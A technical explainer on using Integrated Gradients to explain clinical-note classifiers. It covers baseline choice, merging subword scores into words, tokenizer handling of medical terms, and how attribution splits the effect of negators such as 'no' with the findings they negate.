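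A baseline with a neutral output may still contain information, since a real note with strong evidence on both sides could also have a logit of 0.

### Why the comparisons disagree

Researchers have compared baselines on several kinds of data and reached different recommendations. None of the comparisons below used clinical notes.

| Source | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Enguehard | Deletion tests with three models on film reviews | [MASK] beat [PAD] in all nine combinations |
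| Sinha Roy and Kundu | Baseline outputs for texts of 1 to 100 tokens | At 100 tokens, 0.07 for [MASK] and 1.12 for [PAD] |
| Aghababaei and colleagues | Four baselines with one RoBERTa model on tweets and short sentences | [MASK] did worst in deletion tests; they chose zero |
| Amirahmadi and colleagues | Deletion tests on health-record codes | The mean embedding improved the results |
| Madsen and colleagues | An argument about replacing tokens | A mask is valid if training included masked inputs |

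Some of the disagreement comes from comparing different measures. Sinha Roy and Kundu looked at the baseline output. At a length of one token, the outputs for [MASK] and [PAD] were almost equal, at 1.36 and 1.40, but at 25 tokens they were 0.05 and 0.80. The Padova results fit this pattern fairly well. The output for [MASK] stayed roughly constant with length, while the outputs for [PAD] and the mean levelled off at high values in longer texts. Zero had the output closest to 0 at nearly every length. [MASK] had the smallest completeness error, with zero slightly behind. [MASK] did poorly only in the deletion tests, where all four baselines behaved very similarly.

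The conflict with Enguehard's deletion tests, where the differences between baselines were large, is harder to explain. With DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on one set of film reviews, removing the highest-scoring fifth of the words lowered the probability of the predicted class by 0.445 when the scores came from a [MASK] baseline and by 0.251 when they came from [PAD]. He also tested RoBERTa, so the type of model cannot be the whole explanation.

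Fine-tuning may matter more. A classifier that never saw a mask in fine-tuning won't necessarily give a neutral output for a fully masked text, and two versions of RoBERTa could respond to it differently. The tasks also differ, since the Padova model scores agency on a scale where 0 is a real midpoint, while a film-review classifier chooses between positive and negative and has no output that means "neither". A yes-or-no clinical classifier is more like the film-review models in this respect.

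The tests also differed. Enguehard measured the effect on the model's predicted class. According to Aghababaei's thesis, the Padova tests ranked tokens by absolute score and counted a change in either direction. If a baseline gave large negative scores to unimportant words, the Padova tests would penalise it more than Enguehard's would.

A test can also favour a baseline if it replaces words with the same token the baseline uses. Enguehard's results hint at this. Both the [MASK] and [PAD] sets include gradient times input, a method that uses no baseline. For most models, its scores in the tests that delete words are nearly the same in both sets. In a third test, which replaces words, its scores differ. For BERT on one dataset, it scores −0.438 in the [MASK] set and −0.806 in the [PAD] set. The replacement token probably changed along with the baseline, which would make this test unsuitable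 for comparing the two baselines. The tests that delete words are a fairer comparison, and [MASK] also does better in those.

For a clinical encoder, this leaves [MASK] and the zero embedding as the most reasonable baselines to try first. [PAD] has the weakest justification, since the model never learned to process it, but it is useful for comparison with published studies. This preference is tentative because the Padova texts were short and Sinha Roy and Kundu measured outputs only up to 100 tokens, while a discharge summary can fill all 512 positions.

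### Sequential and discretized variants

Some researchers have changed the method instead of looking for a better single baseline vector. Enguehard was concerned that Integrated Gradients blends all the words with the baseline at once. Halfway along the path for the example note, both "no" and "pneumothorax" are half erased, and the blended sentence may mean something else to the model.

Sequential Integrated Gradients avoids this by giving each token its own baseline, which for "no" is the original note with only that word replaced by [MASK]. The score for entry j of token i's embedding is

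SIGᵢⱼ(x) = (xᵢⱼ − x0ⁱᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x0ⁱ + α(x − x0ⁱ))/∂xᵢⱼ dα

where x0ⁱ is the note with token i masked. Completeness now holds for each token separately. Summed over its entries, a token's score equals F(x) − F(x0ⁱ), the model's output on the note minus its output with that token masked.

A developer who wants one score per token can therefore skip the integral, mask each token in turn and run the classifier. For a note of 500 tokens, that takes 501 ordinary runs, compared with 25,000 gradient calculations at 50 steps per token. Enguehard also divides the scores by their overall size, but this does not affect the ranking.

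The scores no longer add up to a meaningful total, because words that work together can each get credit for the same effect. Suppose the logit rises from −4 to +2 when "no" is masked, and from −4 to −3 when "pneumothorax" is masked. The two words then score −6 and −1, a total of −7, whereas plain Integrated Gradients shares only −3 among all the tokens. Repetition causes the opposite error. If "no pneumothorax" appears in both the findings and the summary, masking either "no" may change the logit little, so both get scores near 0.

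On film reviews, the sequential method beat the plain one in most of Enguehard's comparisons. Aghababaei's thesis also ranks it highest overall, but the article by the same group reports the expected improvement in only one of the two deletion tests on texts of up to about ten tokens, and rejects the method as too slow for so small a gain. Clinical notes are much longer, so there is little reason to expect a large benefit.

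Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, change the path from word to baseline because a blend of the two may lie far from any real word, where the model's gradients are unreliable. Their algorithm starts at the word and searches its nearest neighbours in the embedding table (500 in the main setting) for a suitable next point on the path. It adjusts that neighbour so that every entry in its vector keeps moving towards the baseline, then repeats the search from there.

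Sanyal and Ren's discretized method, run with a [PAD] baseline, beat plain Integrated Gradients in eight of nine settings. The advantage appears to depend on that baseline. In Enguehard's tests of BERT on one set of film reviews, the discretized method scored higher than the plain one with [PAD] (0.292 against 0.235) but lower with [MASK] (0.287 against 0.345). Switching the plain method's baseline from [PAD] to [MASK] therefore raised its score by 0.110, compared with 0.057 from keeping [PAD] and switching to the discretized path.

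The discretized path also takes a lot of computation. The work grows with the product of the number of words, points and neighbours, and the computer has to find the points one after another. Adding points increases the completeness error because it lengthens the path instead of filling it in. When Sanyal and Ren went from 10 to 300 points, the error rose from 2.3% to 11.0%, while the error for plain Integrated Gradients fell from 8.1% to 0.7%. Inserting midpoints between existing points reduces the error, but it slightly weakened the results in one of their tests.

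Sinha Roy and Kundu's version spaces the points evenly along the straight line before moving each one to a nearby word, and it switches the baseline to [MASK]. Their results for plain Integrated Gradients on one dataset are identical to those that Sanyal and Ren obtained with [PAD], so the reported improvement could come from the new path, the new baseline or both. The median completeness error on film reviews was between 15% and 31%, depending on the model and dataset, which is too high for a display in which clinicians compare the sizes of scores.

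### Choosing for a particular classifier

No published comparison establishes which baseline is best for clinical notes, so a developer has to test the baselines on their own classifier. The test that takes the least compute is to run the classifier on each baseline and record the output. A baseline made of copies of one vector contains nothing from the note except its length, so one run per length is enough. For a classifier with a 512-token limit, reasonable lengths might be 50, 150, 300 and 510 tokens, adjusted to the hospital's own notes.

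The model's output on the baseline should be reasonably close to the chosen reference, such as even odds, and should not change with note length. Suppose the logit for a padding baseline is 0.5 for a short note and 2 for a long one. If both notes have a logit of −4, their attributions would sum to −4.5 and −6, and the longer note would appear to contain stronger evidence only because it is longer.

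The next step is to compute the scores under at least two of the remaining baselines for a sample of notes, including some with negated findings. Each baseline may need its own number of integration steps, because the Padova group found larger completeness errors for [PAD] and the mean than for zero and [MASK]. Using the same number for all of them could make a numerical error look like a real difference between baselines.

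The following scores for the example note are invented, but show what to look for. [PAD] is included for comparison.

| | Zero | [MASK] | [PAD] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline output (logit) | −1.0 | −2.0 | +0.5 |
| Small left | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| pleural | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| effusion | −0.5 | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| no | −1.9 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| pneumothorax | −0.2 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Punctuation | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.2 |
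| Total | −3.0 | −2.0 | −4.5 |

"No" has the largest score under all three baselines, and its value hardly changes. The score for "effusion" ranges from −0.4 to −1.0, so its exact size means little. "Pneumothorax" counts against the condition under the zero and [PAD] baselines but in favour of it under [MASK]. A developer who had tried only one baseline would have reported the sign of that score as a fact about the model, when it depends on the baseline.

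Small scores often change sign by chance, so the comparison should cover only the words that a display would highlight. For those words, the developer should report every sign change and every large rank change, along with the baselines and the model's output for each. For this note, the developer would report that "no" ranks first with every baseline and that the sign of "pneumothorax" depends on the baseline.

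## Combining scores from embedding dimensions and subword pieces into words

In a standard-size BERT model, a word that the tokenizer cuts into five pieces has 5 × 768 = 3,840 scores, but a clinician can use only one. The developer first reduces each token's 768 scores to a single number and then merges the numbers for each word's tokens. Both steps can change the ranking of the words in a note, and some methods also lose whether a word raised or lowered the model's output.

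### From embedding dimensions to a token

The token scores in the earlier sections are signed sums of these 768 numbers. Two alternatives that ignore the signs are adding the absolute values and taking the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of the squared scores). The table applies all three methods to two tokens in a toy model with two entries per embedding.

| Method | Token A: +1.0 and −1.0 | Token B: −0.3 and −0.3 |
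|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sum of absolute values | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| L2 norm | 1.41 | 0.42 |

Only the signed sum preserves both completeness and the direction of a token's effect. The two scores of token A cancel, so the token added nothing to the change in the output. The unsigned methods still rank it above token B, which lowered the output by 0.6. Some researchers use the mean, which is the signed sum divided by 768. It keeps the signs and the ranking, but the token scores add up to only 1/768 of the change in the output.

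The unsigned methods also give scores that depend on the choice of axes for the embedding space, which makes them hard to interpret because individual embedding entries have no fixed meaning. A token's signed sum is the dot product of its difference from the baseline and the average gradient along the path. Suppose that for token A these vectors are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees and adjusting the rest of the network to match would leave the model's outputs unchanged, but the vectors would become (√2, 0) and (0, −√2). The signed sum would still be 0, while the sum of absolute values would fall from 2 to 0.

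Some evidence favours the norm. In *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Zaman and Belinkov (2022) reasoned that a faithful method should give similar explanations for similar inputs, such as a sentence and its translation. They fine-tuned two multilingual models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They compared the scores of English words with those of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French. For Integrated Gradients, the average correlation was 0.61 when scores were combined using the norm and 0.19 when they were combined using the mean.

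However, agreement between translations is weak evidence that a score explains the prediction. In the same test, a method that only reads a layer's activations reached 0.70 with the norm, although its scores do not depend on which output the user wants to explain. The norm may therefore agree more because it reflects properties that a word keeps in translation, such as being a noun, whether or not they affected the answer. Agreement is also harder to reach with signed scores, because a small score can easily change sign from one language to another.

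A clinician needs to know whether a word counted for or against a pneumothorax, so the signed sum is the better choice for clinical notes. If a developer wants to rank words only by the size of their effect, it is safer to sum the signed scores first and then take the absolute value.

### How tokenizers split clinical terms

How much merging a note needs depends on the tokenizer's vocabulary. *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (Boecking, Usuyama and colleagues, 2022) compares three models on common radiology terms. ClinicalBERT's vocabulary was built from Wikipedia and books, PubMedBERT's from biomedical articles, and CXR-BERT's from biomedical abstracts, hospital notes and chest X-ray reports.

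| Term | ClinicalBERT | PubMedBERT | CXR-BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia | whole | whole | whole |
| effusion | e-ff-usion | whole | whole |
| pneumothorax | p-ne-um-oth-orax | whole | whole |
| cardiomegaly | card-io-me-gal-y | cardio-me-gal-y | whole |

A model trained on clinical notes can thus still have a general vocabulary, because continued pretraining normally keeps the original tokenizer. *CharacterBERT* (2020) built a medical vocabulary and compared it with BERT's general one on a medical sample of a million tokens. About 13% of word occurrences stayed whole with the medical vocabulary but broke into two or more pieces with the general one.

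Specialised vocabularies reduce the problem but do not remove it. *A self-supervised text-vision framework for automated brain abnormality detection* (2024) lists "haemorrhage" as five pieces in BERT and one in NeuroBERT, a model with a vocabulary for brain imaging. NeuroBERT still splits "parenchyma" in two. *ModernBERT is More Efficient than Conventional BERT for Chest CT Findings Classification* (2025) found that the term for "main bronchus" in Japanese chest CT reports took four tokens in a BERT model and two in a ModernBERT model.

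A developer can check the split by running the tokenizer on real sentences from the hospital's notes. Testing isolated words can be misleading because some tokenizers treat a word differently after a space than at the start of a text. In a case-sensitive model, "PNEUMOTHORAX" in a heading may also split differently from "pneumothorax" in a sentence.

Subword pieces often don't match medical word parts. *Enhancing Clinical Concept Extraction with Contextual Embeddings* (2019) notes that BERT splits "appendicitis" into "app", "end", "icit" and "is", which breaks up the suffix "-itis" (inflammation). It adds that this split isn't necessarily bad for the model.

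A later paper, *Biomedical Language Models are Robust to Sub-optimal Tokenization* (2023), supports that caution. It looked at which words PubMedBERT represents as similar to "neuroradiography", which the model splits into "neuroradi" and "ography". The nearest neighbours by word embedding included "herniography", which shares the second piece but concerns a different part of the body. The nearest neighbours by the model's [CLS] embedding included "neurography", which shares neither piece. The model had apparently assembled the meaning of the whole word, so a score on a fragment such as "ography" is not very informative on its own.

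### From subword pieces to a word

Suppose that a classifier uses ClinicalBERT's vocabulary, that the five pieces of "pneumothorax" score 0.10, −0.05, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, and that the single token "no" scores −1.5. (These numbers are separate from the earlier scores for the example note.) The developer can merge the five piece scores by taking their sum, mean or maximum.

| Merging rule | "pneumothorax" | "no" | Ratio of magnitudes |
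|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | −1.50 | 3 to 1 |
| Mean | 0.10 | −1.50 | 15 to 1 |
| Maximum | 0.30 | −1.50 | 5 to 1 |

Averaging the token scores would lead a reader to conclude that "pneumothorax" hardly mattered. Summing the same token scores gives the word a score a third as large as that of "no" and opposite in sign.

The sum preserves completeness. It gives the whole word's share of the change in the output along the path from the baseline to the real embeddings, and it does not depend on where the word is split into pieces. The two words together contribute −1.5 + 0.5 = −1.0 to the total. The mean would give −1.4 and the maximum −1.2, neither of which matches their actual contribution.

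Averaging also makes words hard to compare within a note. With ClinicalBERT's vocabulary, it divides the total score of "pneumothorax" by five and that of "effusion" by three, but leaves "pneumonia" unchanged. If the hospital switched to a model that keeps "pneumothorax" whole, the displayed score could rise fivefold even if the word's total effect were the same in both models.

Averaging makes more sense when the token scores are unsigned. Absolute values cannot cancel, so every extra piece raises the sum, and long technical words tend to rank near the top. Averaging compensates for that, but a developer who keeps the signs needs it much less.

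*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) scores each word by the maximum over its pieces to compare several explanation methods with the words people highlighted in film reviews, hateful posts and ungrammatical sentences. The procedure also excludes negative scores before it selects the top words. This is a reasonable way to test whether a method finds the words that people would mark as supporting a label, but for a "pneumothorax present" logit it would remove "no". Even without that exclusion, the maximum misrepresents words that lower the output. For example, a word whose pieces score −0.60, −0.50 and +0.05 has a maximum of +0.05 but a sum of −1.05.

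Merging cannot repair unreliable token scores. *On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (2025) compared aggregating fine-grained scores into words with altering whole words in the audio and measuring the effect. Altering whole words gave much more consistent results on word-based tasks. With aggregation, agreement never rose above 0.6 on one group of tasks, although the researchers had expected it to smooth out small variations. A word in text has a handful of pieces rather than many short slices of sound, but the finding is still a reason to check important merged scores by removing the whole word and running the classifier again.

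### Matching pieces to words by character position

To merge pieces, the software has to know which ones belong together. BERT's "##" marks are enough for ordinary words, but other tokenizers use different marks, and BERT splits at every punctuation mark without adding "##". A more general method uses character offsets, the positions in the text where each token starts and ends. In the example note, "no" runs from position 29 to 31 and "pneumothorax" from 32 to 44, so the piece "oth", from 37 to 40, belongs to "pneumothorax".

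Aghababaei's thesis includes code for this, written for RoBERTa and non-clinical text. It uses spaCy, an open-source language library, to divide the text into words, and proceeds as follows:

1. Remove the special tokens, and record the offsets and scores of the remaining pieces.
2. Run spaCy on the same text, record the offsets of its words, and set every word's score to 0.
3. Start with the first piece and the first word. If the piece starts inside the word, add its score to the word.
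4. If that piece also ends inside the word, go to the next piece. Otherwise, go to the next word.
5. If a piece starts before the current word, skip the piece. If it starts after the word, go to the next word.
6. Repeat until the pieces or the words run out.

Step 5 can silently lose scores. Some tokenizers count the space before a word as part of the token, so the offsets of "no" would be 28 to 31, while spaCy's word starts at 29. The code would then skip the token and give "no" a score of 0, as it would for every other single-token word that follows a space. "Pneumothorax" would lose the score of its first piece.

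A different error occurs when a piece covers parts of two words, which can happen with tokenizers that join several punctuation marks into one token. The code adds the piece's entire score to the first word and nothing to the second.

Both errors are easy to prevent. The developer can trim spaces from the offsets before matching and can join two words into one unit for display whenever a piece overlaps both. The word scores should then add up to the same total as the token scores. If the totals differ, the software has dropped a piece or counted one twice. This check does not catch a score assigned to the wrong word, so the developer should also inspect some notes by eye.

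Clinical notes contain many strings where it is unclear what counts as a word. The examples below follow from how the tokenizers and word splitters work, not from a published test.

| Text | What can go wrong | Better unit to display |
|---|---|---|
| non-tender | A splitter that cuts at hyphens gives "non" and "tender" separate scores | The whole hyphenated term |
| 0.5 mg | Merging by "##" alone leaves "0", "." and "5" apart | The number with its unit |
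| w/o (without) | A split at the slash breaks a negator into three fragments | The whole abbreviation |
| [\*\*2101-5-3\*\*] | Every bracket, asterisk and number in a de-identified date gets its own score | One unit labelled "date" |

A single de-identification mark can contain a dozen tokens. If their summed score is large, the classifier may have learned from the way the database hides names and dates, which would not carry over to the hospital's live notes. Developers sometimes delete these marks before running the model. The offsets then refer to the cleaned text, so if the display uses the original note, every score after the first deleted mark appears in the wrong place.

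### What published clinical pipelines do

Three studies that applied Integrated Gradients to clinical text handled pieces and short words in different ways.

| Study | Prediction | Subword pieces | Removed before display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | Malignancy of kidney tumours from CT reports | Averaged | Words of one or two characters |
| Gao and colleagues | Death in hospital from heart failure admission notes | Left separate | Numbers, separators, and tokens of one or two characters |
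| Funnell and colleagues | Drugs involved in a death from death records | Left separate | Nothing reported |

Fan and colleagues summed the absolute attributions over the embedding dimensions, then averaged the sums over each word's subword pieces. They kept the 15 highest-scoring words in each report and averaged each word's score over its occurrences. They describe a larger result as a stronger positive contribution to the prediction of malignancy, but absolute values don't show whether a word raised or lowered the predicted risk. For example, the highlighted words include "unchanged" and "simple", from a report of simple cysts that the model correctly classified as benign. These words probably lowered the predicted risk, but they would still have positive scores, just like "huge" and "irregularly".

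The filter for short words has a more serious effect because it removes the two-letter word "no". If "no" scores −1.5 and "pneumothorax" scores +0.50, the display shows only "pneumothorax", which looks like evidence for the condition the radiologist ruled out. The filter keeps longer negators such as "not" and "denies", so a reader might not notice that "no" is missing.

The filter also removes measurements. One report quoted by Fan and colleagues describes a lesion of 2.3 cm. A BERT tokenizer splits this into "2", ".", "3" and "cm", and the filter removes all four because none is longer than two characters. In a separate analysis of data they had extracted from the reports, lesion size was the most important characteristic. Their word ranking could not have shown whether the text model also relied on it.

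Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Prognostic Evaluation Precision of Hospital Outcomes for Heart Failure*, applied a similar filter to tokens rather than merged words. They give the example of "extubated" (taken off a breathing tube), which the tokenizer splits into "ex", "##tub" and "##ated". The filter would remove "ex" and leave two fragments that could equally come from its opposite, "intubated". It would also remove "HF", the usual abbreviation for heart failure.

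The researchers recognised part of the problem, noting in their discussion that negation can change the meaning of a word such as "fall", which was among their 20 most important terms. They plan to use NegEx, an algorithm that detects negated terms. NegEx could detect the negation in "no falls", but to show how the model responded to "no", they would also have to keep that word's score.

Hiding "of" and "in" from a ranked list is reasonable. A safer filter would run only after merging and use an explicit list of words to hide, excluding negators, measurements and clinical abbreviations. The display could also show the total score of the hidden words, so readers can see whether the filter has removed anything important.

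In *Improving drug identification in overdose death surveillance*, Funnell, Petousis and colleagues (2026) left the subword pieces visible and coloured each one green or red according to the sign of its score. One record contained a misspelling of the drug flualprazolam, which was displayed as "flu#ap#raz#ola#m". A human had labelled the record as not involving a benzodiazepine, but the model gave a probability of 0.58 that one was involved, and the researchers judged the model to be right. Showing the pieces lets a developer see which fragments of an unfamiliar spelling the model responded to.

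Five shades of colour within one drug name are harder for a clinician to use. Another record in the study has a negative score on "sequel", which is probably the first piece of "sequelae", the lasting effects of an injury. A reader who does not know this would misread the word, and even one who does would have to add up the scores of its pieces. Merging the pieces by offsets would display the word as it appears in the record, misspellings included, and the developer could keep the piece scores in a separate view.

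### Negating prefixes

Some negators are prefixes, as in "afebrile" (without fever) and "nontender" (not painful when pressed). Merging the subword pieces gives each of these words one score, which covers both the prefix and the finding it negates. Aghababaei gives a similar example, in which "un", "mot" and "ivated" are merged into "unmotivated". Joining separate words, as in "not tender", requires another step, so the same clinical finding can appear as one unit or two depending on how the clinician wrote it.

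The prefix often cannot be shown separately because tokenizers do not isolate it. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) tested the tokenizers of at least eight language models on 2,089 English words with negating prefixes or suffixes. Even the best tokenizer separated the prefix or suffix at most 75% of the time. In "asymmetric", for instance, the negating "a" often ended up inside the piece "as", so the prefix had no score of its own.

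Poor splitting did not seem to stop the models from recognising negation. After fine-tuning, the smaller models told negated from non-negated words with more than 93% accuracy, and correct splitting was at most weakly linked to correct answers. The models apparently relied on having learned the whole word. When the researchers attached negating prefixes to invented words, as in "dis-roagly", the large models they tested did relatively badly, even where the tokenizer had isolated the prefix.

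The test's definition of negation differs slightly from a clinician's. One of GPT-4's 235 errors was failing to classify "hypoglycemia" as negated. The prefix indicates a deficiency, but in a clinical note the word means that low blood sugar is present. Developers who list negating prefixes for clinical text should leave out "hypo-".

Recognising a negative word is also easier than using it to answer a question about a passage. Tan and Blanco (2026) tested this in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* with CondaQA, a set of questions about passages that contain negation. RoBERTa-large answered 51.3% correctly when the negation was a prefix or suffix and 57.2% when it was a single word such as "not". BERT-large scored almost the same on both, at 47.0% and 46.9%.

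They then trained the models further to predict whether the next sentence of a text would contain a negation. Training on prefixes and suffixes helped most, and raised RoBERTa-large's overall accuracy from 54.1% to 68.0%. Much of that gain may be unrelated to negation, since further training on sentences without negation raised accuracy to 63.9%. BERT-large gained less, rising from 46.8% to 50.1%, but further training on sentences without negation lowered its accuracy to 46.0%.

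Both studies used general English, so they don't show how well a clinical classifier handles "afebrile" or "nontender". Attribution scores don't show this either, because a large score for "afebrile" may come from the prefix, the link with fever, or the kinds of notes in which the word usually appears. A developer can test the prefix directly by replacing "afebrile" with "febrile" and running the classifier again. If the output of a model that predicts infection barely changes, the prefix has little effect on its prediction for that note, whatever score the merged word received.

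## What the score of a negating word means

Most negators in clinical notes are separate words, so they get their own attribution scores. But "no" carries almost no information about a pneumothorax until the word "pneumothorax" follows. The two words produce one effect together, and Integrated Gradients has to divide it between them, so the score for "no" alone doesn't measure how strongly the negation affected the model's output.

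### One effect divided between two words

A model with two inputs is enough to show the problem. Let n be 1 if the note contains "no" and 0 otherwise, and let p be the same for "pneumothorax". The output for "pneumothorax present" is

F = 2p − 3np

"Pneumothorax" on its own raises the output by 2. The term −3np is an interaction between the two words. It lowers the output by 3 when both are present and is 0 otherwise.

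| | "Pneumothorax" absent | "Pneumothorax" present |
|---|---|---|
| "No" absent | 0 | 2 |
| "No" present | 0 | −1 |

The baseline contains neither word. On the straight line from the baseline to the note, n and p both equal α. The gradient with respect to n is −3p, or −3α, which averages −1.5. The gradient with respect to p is 2 − 3n, or 2 − 3α, which averages +0.5. Each input changes by 1, so the scores equal these averages, −1.5 for "no" and +0.5 for "pneumothorax". They add up to −1, as completeness requires.

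Deleting one word at a time gives different numbers from the scores. Deleting "no" raises the output from −1 to 2, so the word was lowering it by 3, twice the size of its score. Deleting "pneumothorax" raises the output from −1 to 0, so that word was lowering it by 1, even though its score is positive.

Both calculations are correct. Deletion measures a word's effect while the other word stays in place. Integrated Gradients averages gradients over a path on which both words appear gradually. For the first two-thirds of that path, adding more of "pneumothorax" raises the output. In the last third, there is enough of "no" to reverse the effect. The deletion effects add up to −4 instead of −1 because deletion, like Sequential Integrated Gradients, counts the interaction between the words twice, once for each word.

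In this model Integrated Gradients splits the interaction equally, with −1.5 going to each word. That depends on the form of the interaction. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, work through a function in which one of the two inputs is squared, and the squared input gets two-thirds of the interaction. Squaring n or p in the example has no effect on the four outputs in the table, because 0 and 1 are their own squares, but it changes the scores:

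| Model | "No" | "Pneumothorax" |
|---|---|---|
| F = 2p − 3np | −1.5 | +0.5 |
| F = 2p − 3np² | −1.0 | 0 |
| F = 2p − 3n²p | −2.0 | +1.0 |

The three models produce the same output for every combination of words that a radiologist could write. They differ only on blends of the note and the baseline, such as half of "no" with half of "pneumothorax". Implementation invariance does not apply, because it covers only models that agree on every input, including blends. The separate scores therefore depend partly on how the model responds to inputs that never occur in real notes.

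### Measuring the interaction itself

A clinician who wants to know whether the classifier combined "no" with "pneumothorax" needs the −3, which neither score shows. A developer can compute it with four ordinary runs of the model: the output with both words, minus the output with only "no", minus the output with only "pneumothorax", plus the output with neither. In the example, that is −1 − 0 − 2 + 0 = −3. In a real note, the other words would normally stay in place in all four runs.

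Four runs are cheap if the developer already knows which pair to test. Searching a 500-token note for unknown pairs is another matter, because it contains 124,750 of them. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced Integrated Hessians, which uses derivatives instead of deletions. An attribution score is itself a function of the input, so they apply Integrated Gradients a second time, to the score. The result shows how much token j contributed to the score of token i:

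Γᵢⱼ = (xᵢ − x0ᵢ)(xⱼ − x0ⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F(x0 + αβ(x − x0))/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ dα dβ

The second derivative measures how the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. In the example it is −3 everywhere, and αβ averages 1/4, so the formula gives −0.75 in each direction, or −1.5 for the pair, which is only half of the interaction. The other half stays in the single-word terms, which are −0.75 for "no" and +1.25 for "pneumothorax". Janizek and colleagues interpret a single-word term as the word's main effect after subtracting its interactions, but in this model "no" has no effect by itself.

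Baniecki and colleagues call this leakage and demonstrate it on a 760-parameter transformer they trained to add and subtract whole numbers. A minus sign works much like a negating word, since it has no value until a number follows, but Integrated Hessians gave the sign an effect of its own.

Their alternative, Meta-IG, keeps "no" in the text and computes its Integrated Gradients score while varying which other words are present. The score of "no" by itself is its individual effect, and the rest of its score comes from interactions with other words.

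| Method | "No" alone | "Pneumothorax" alone | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | −1.5 | +0.5 | Not reported |
| Integrated Hessians | −0.75 | +1.25 | −1.5 |
| Meta-IG, or four runs | 0 | +2 | −3 |

All three rows add up to −1, but only the last one matches how the model was built. But Meta-IG needs a lot of computation. The example note has eight words and punctuation marks in total, so explaining the score of "no" exactly would take 128 Integrated Gradients calculations, one for each combination of the other seven. Longer texts require sampling. Baniecki and colleagues describe their language-model results as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts, one of them about pulmonary embolism on chest CT, and acknowledge that a rigorous comparison would need faithfulness tests.

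There is more evidence on negation in text for Integrated Hessians, though it comes from film reviews. Janizek and colleagues compared two classifiers on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A fine-tuned DistilBERT rated it positive with 98.2% confidence and had a positive interaction between "not" and "bad". A simpler convolutional network rated it negative with 97.6% confidence and had mostly negative interactions, including one between "movie" and "bad". The method could likewise show whether "no" reverses the effect of a negated finding or merely adds to the evidence.

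The method needs second derivatives, which are 0 in networks built from ReLU, a function made of two straight lines. Janizek and colleagues replace ReLU with a smooth approximation when they compute the explanation, without retraining the network. BERT doesn't need this step because it already uses a smooth function. The bigger difficulty is the number of second derivatives, which is 768 × 768 = 589,824 for each pair of tokens in a standard BERT model. A developer interested in one negator can avoid most of this computation by differentiating that word's total score, which gives its interactions with all other tokens at once.

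Integrated Directional Gradients (Sikdar, Bhattacharya and Heese, 2021) scores groups of tokens. It integrates the gradient in the direction that moves a whole group from the baseline to its real embeddings. Apart from scaling, this integral equals the sum of the group's Integrated Gradients scores. For "no pneumothorax", it therefore reflects the total of −1 and does not isolate the interaction of −3.

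Hierarchical explanations show how a prediction builds up from words to phrases. *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection* (2020) introduces HEDGE, which starts with the whole text and repeatedly splits it where the interaction between the two sides is weakest. A negator that interacts strongly with its finding should therefore stay attached to it until late. The survey *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) describes a sentence that a model misclassified because it failed to capture the interaction between "never" and "fails". HEDGE revealed this error, but an earlier method that builds phrases from the bottom up did not.

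According to *PE* (2024), HEDGE neglects interactions between separated words. This is a drawback for clinical notes because radiologists often write lists such as "no effusion, consolidation or pneumothorax". Any continuous segment that contains both "no" and "pneumothorax" also contains the other two findings, so HEDGE cannot show this pair by itself.

When a finding's negator is known, the four-run calculation is the most direct way to answer the clinician's question. The other methods are more useful for discovering links that nobody thought to test, such as the effect of a "no" on a finding in the next sentence.

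### Three reasons for a low score

If "no" gets a score close to 0 in a note that rules out a pneumothorax, the model may be ignoring the negation. It may also be using the negation while Integrated Gradients assigns most of the effect to "pneumothorax". Or the baseline may already resemble "no", so the word's embedding changes little along the path from baseline to input.

The small models below show how similar these cases can look. In the first row, the model has learned to treat the word "pneumothorax" itself as a sign of absence, which could happen if most training reports mention the condition only to rule it out. In the second, the model responds to "no" only when "pneumothorax" is almost complete. The third row uses the original model with a baseline of n = 0.9 instead of n = 0.

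| Reason for the low score | Model | "No" | "Pneumothorax" | Output without "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores negation | −p | 0 | −1.0 | −1 |
| Finding gets the credit | 2p − 3np⁹ | −0.3 | −0.7 | 2 |
| Baseline resembles "no" | 2p − 3np | −0.15 | −0.85 | 2 |

In all three cases, the model outputs −1 for the full note and "pneumothorax" has most of the score. Deleting "no" identifies the model that ignores negation, because its output stays at −1 while the other two models' outputs rise to 2. A hospital most needs to find that model, because it would also miss a real pneumothorax.

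If the output does change, the developer can recompute the scores with a different baseline. With n at 0 in the baseline, the score for "no" in the last row changes from −0.15 to −1.5, which shows that the baseline caused the small score. If the score stays close to zero under several dissimilar baselines, the method is probably attributing the negator's effect to the finding. Among the common baselines, a mean embedding from reports full of negated findings is the most likely to hide a negator's effect, because it already includes part of the negator's embedding.

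The edit should produce text that a clinician might write. Deleting "denies" from "patient denies chest pain" leaves a fragment, and the odd grammar may itself change the model's output. Replacing "denies" with "reports" is a better test, as is replacing "negative for" with "positive for". If the note rules out a pneumothorax twice, both mentions need the same edit.

A second test changes the wording but keeps the meaning. Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, worked with two radiologists to pair negated findings with affirmative equivalents, such as "no cardiomegaly" and "normal heart size". A classifier for an enlarged heart should give nearly the same output for both, and a very different one for "cardiomegaly". A model that reacts to the word "no" wherever it appears might pass the first test but fail this one.

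### Negation in medical models

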